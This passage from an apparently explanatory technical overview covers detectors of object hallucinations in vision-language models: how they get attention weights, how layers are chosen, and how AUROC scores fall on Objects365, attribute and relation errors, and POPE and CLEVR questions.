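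Scoring an answer takes little time, but generating 25 answers takes about 25 times as much computation as generating one. The chosen answer can still contain hallucinations, and LookBack doesn't mark them.

### Getting the weights and choosing the layers

Many systems never store the attention weights that these detectors need, because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention process the sequence in blocks and keep only the weighted sum of the values. A developer can switch to slower code that stores the weights, or recompute them for the object words alone. Recomputing them needs little memory but means changing the software that runs the model. For a sequence of 700 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's complete attention tables take up about 1 GB at two bytes per weight, compared with about 1.4 MB for the weights of one word.

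Users of closed models cannot access the weights, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge for LookBack. Hidden vectors are also unavailable. NLL still works if the provider reports token probabilities. Otherwise, the user can question the model about each object or have a second model check the caption.

PAS may also fail on models in which a token can attend to only part of the earlier sequence. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues note that their observations come from models with full attention and may not hold for such designs.

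The best layers for SVAR and PAS differ between models and between image collections, so a developer needs labelled captions to choose them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Chen and colleagues used layers 2 to 21 for SVAR on COCO and layers 10 to 35 on Objects365, while the best layer for PAS was 14 on COCO and 34 on Objects365. New versions of a model also need new settings, as with Qwen3.5-9B, where the range for SVAR was only layers 2 to 5.

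### Beyond object names in captions

Most of the evidence comes from tests on the 80 COCO classes, and scores drop when the test covers more kinds of object. On the 365 classes of Objects365, Park and Li measured an AUROC of 64.9% for SVAR and 72.6% for GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, about ten points lower than on COCO.

They also ran a small test on wrong attributes and wrong relations. A wrong attribute is, for example, calling a blue car red, which a model can do even when it attends to the right car. A wrong relation is, for example, placing a cat on a table when the cat is under it. GPT-4o labelled the captions of 500 images, and each detector averaged its scores over the words of the phrase. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR reached 67.0% for attributes and 61.2% for relations, while GLSim reached 77.2% and 70.0%.

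Lai and colleagues tested SVAR on yes/no questions from POPE. It scored 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is close to chance, and 61.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 73.5% for the entropy of Qwen's output. On CLEVR's questions about colour, material and position, SVAR scored 50.8% for LLaVA and 73.0% for Qwen3-VL.

The models in these comparisons are also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues caution that the most capable models may hallucinate at different rates. A different rate would change the share of a detector's warnings that are correct, even if its AUROC stayed the same.
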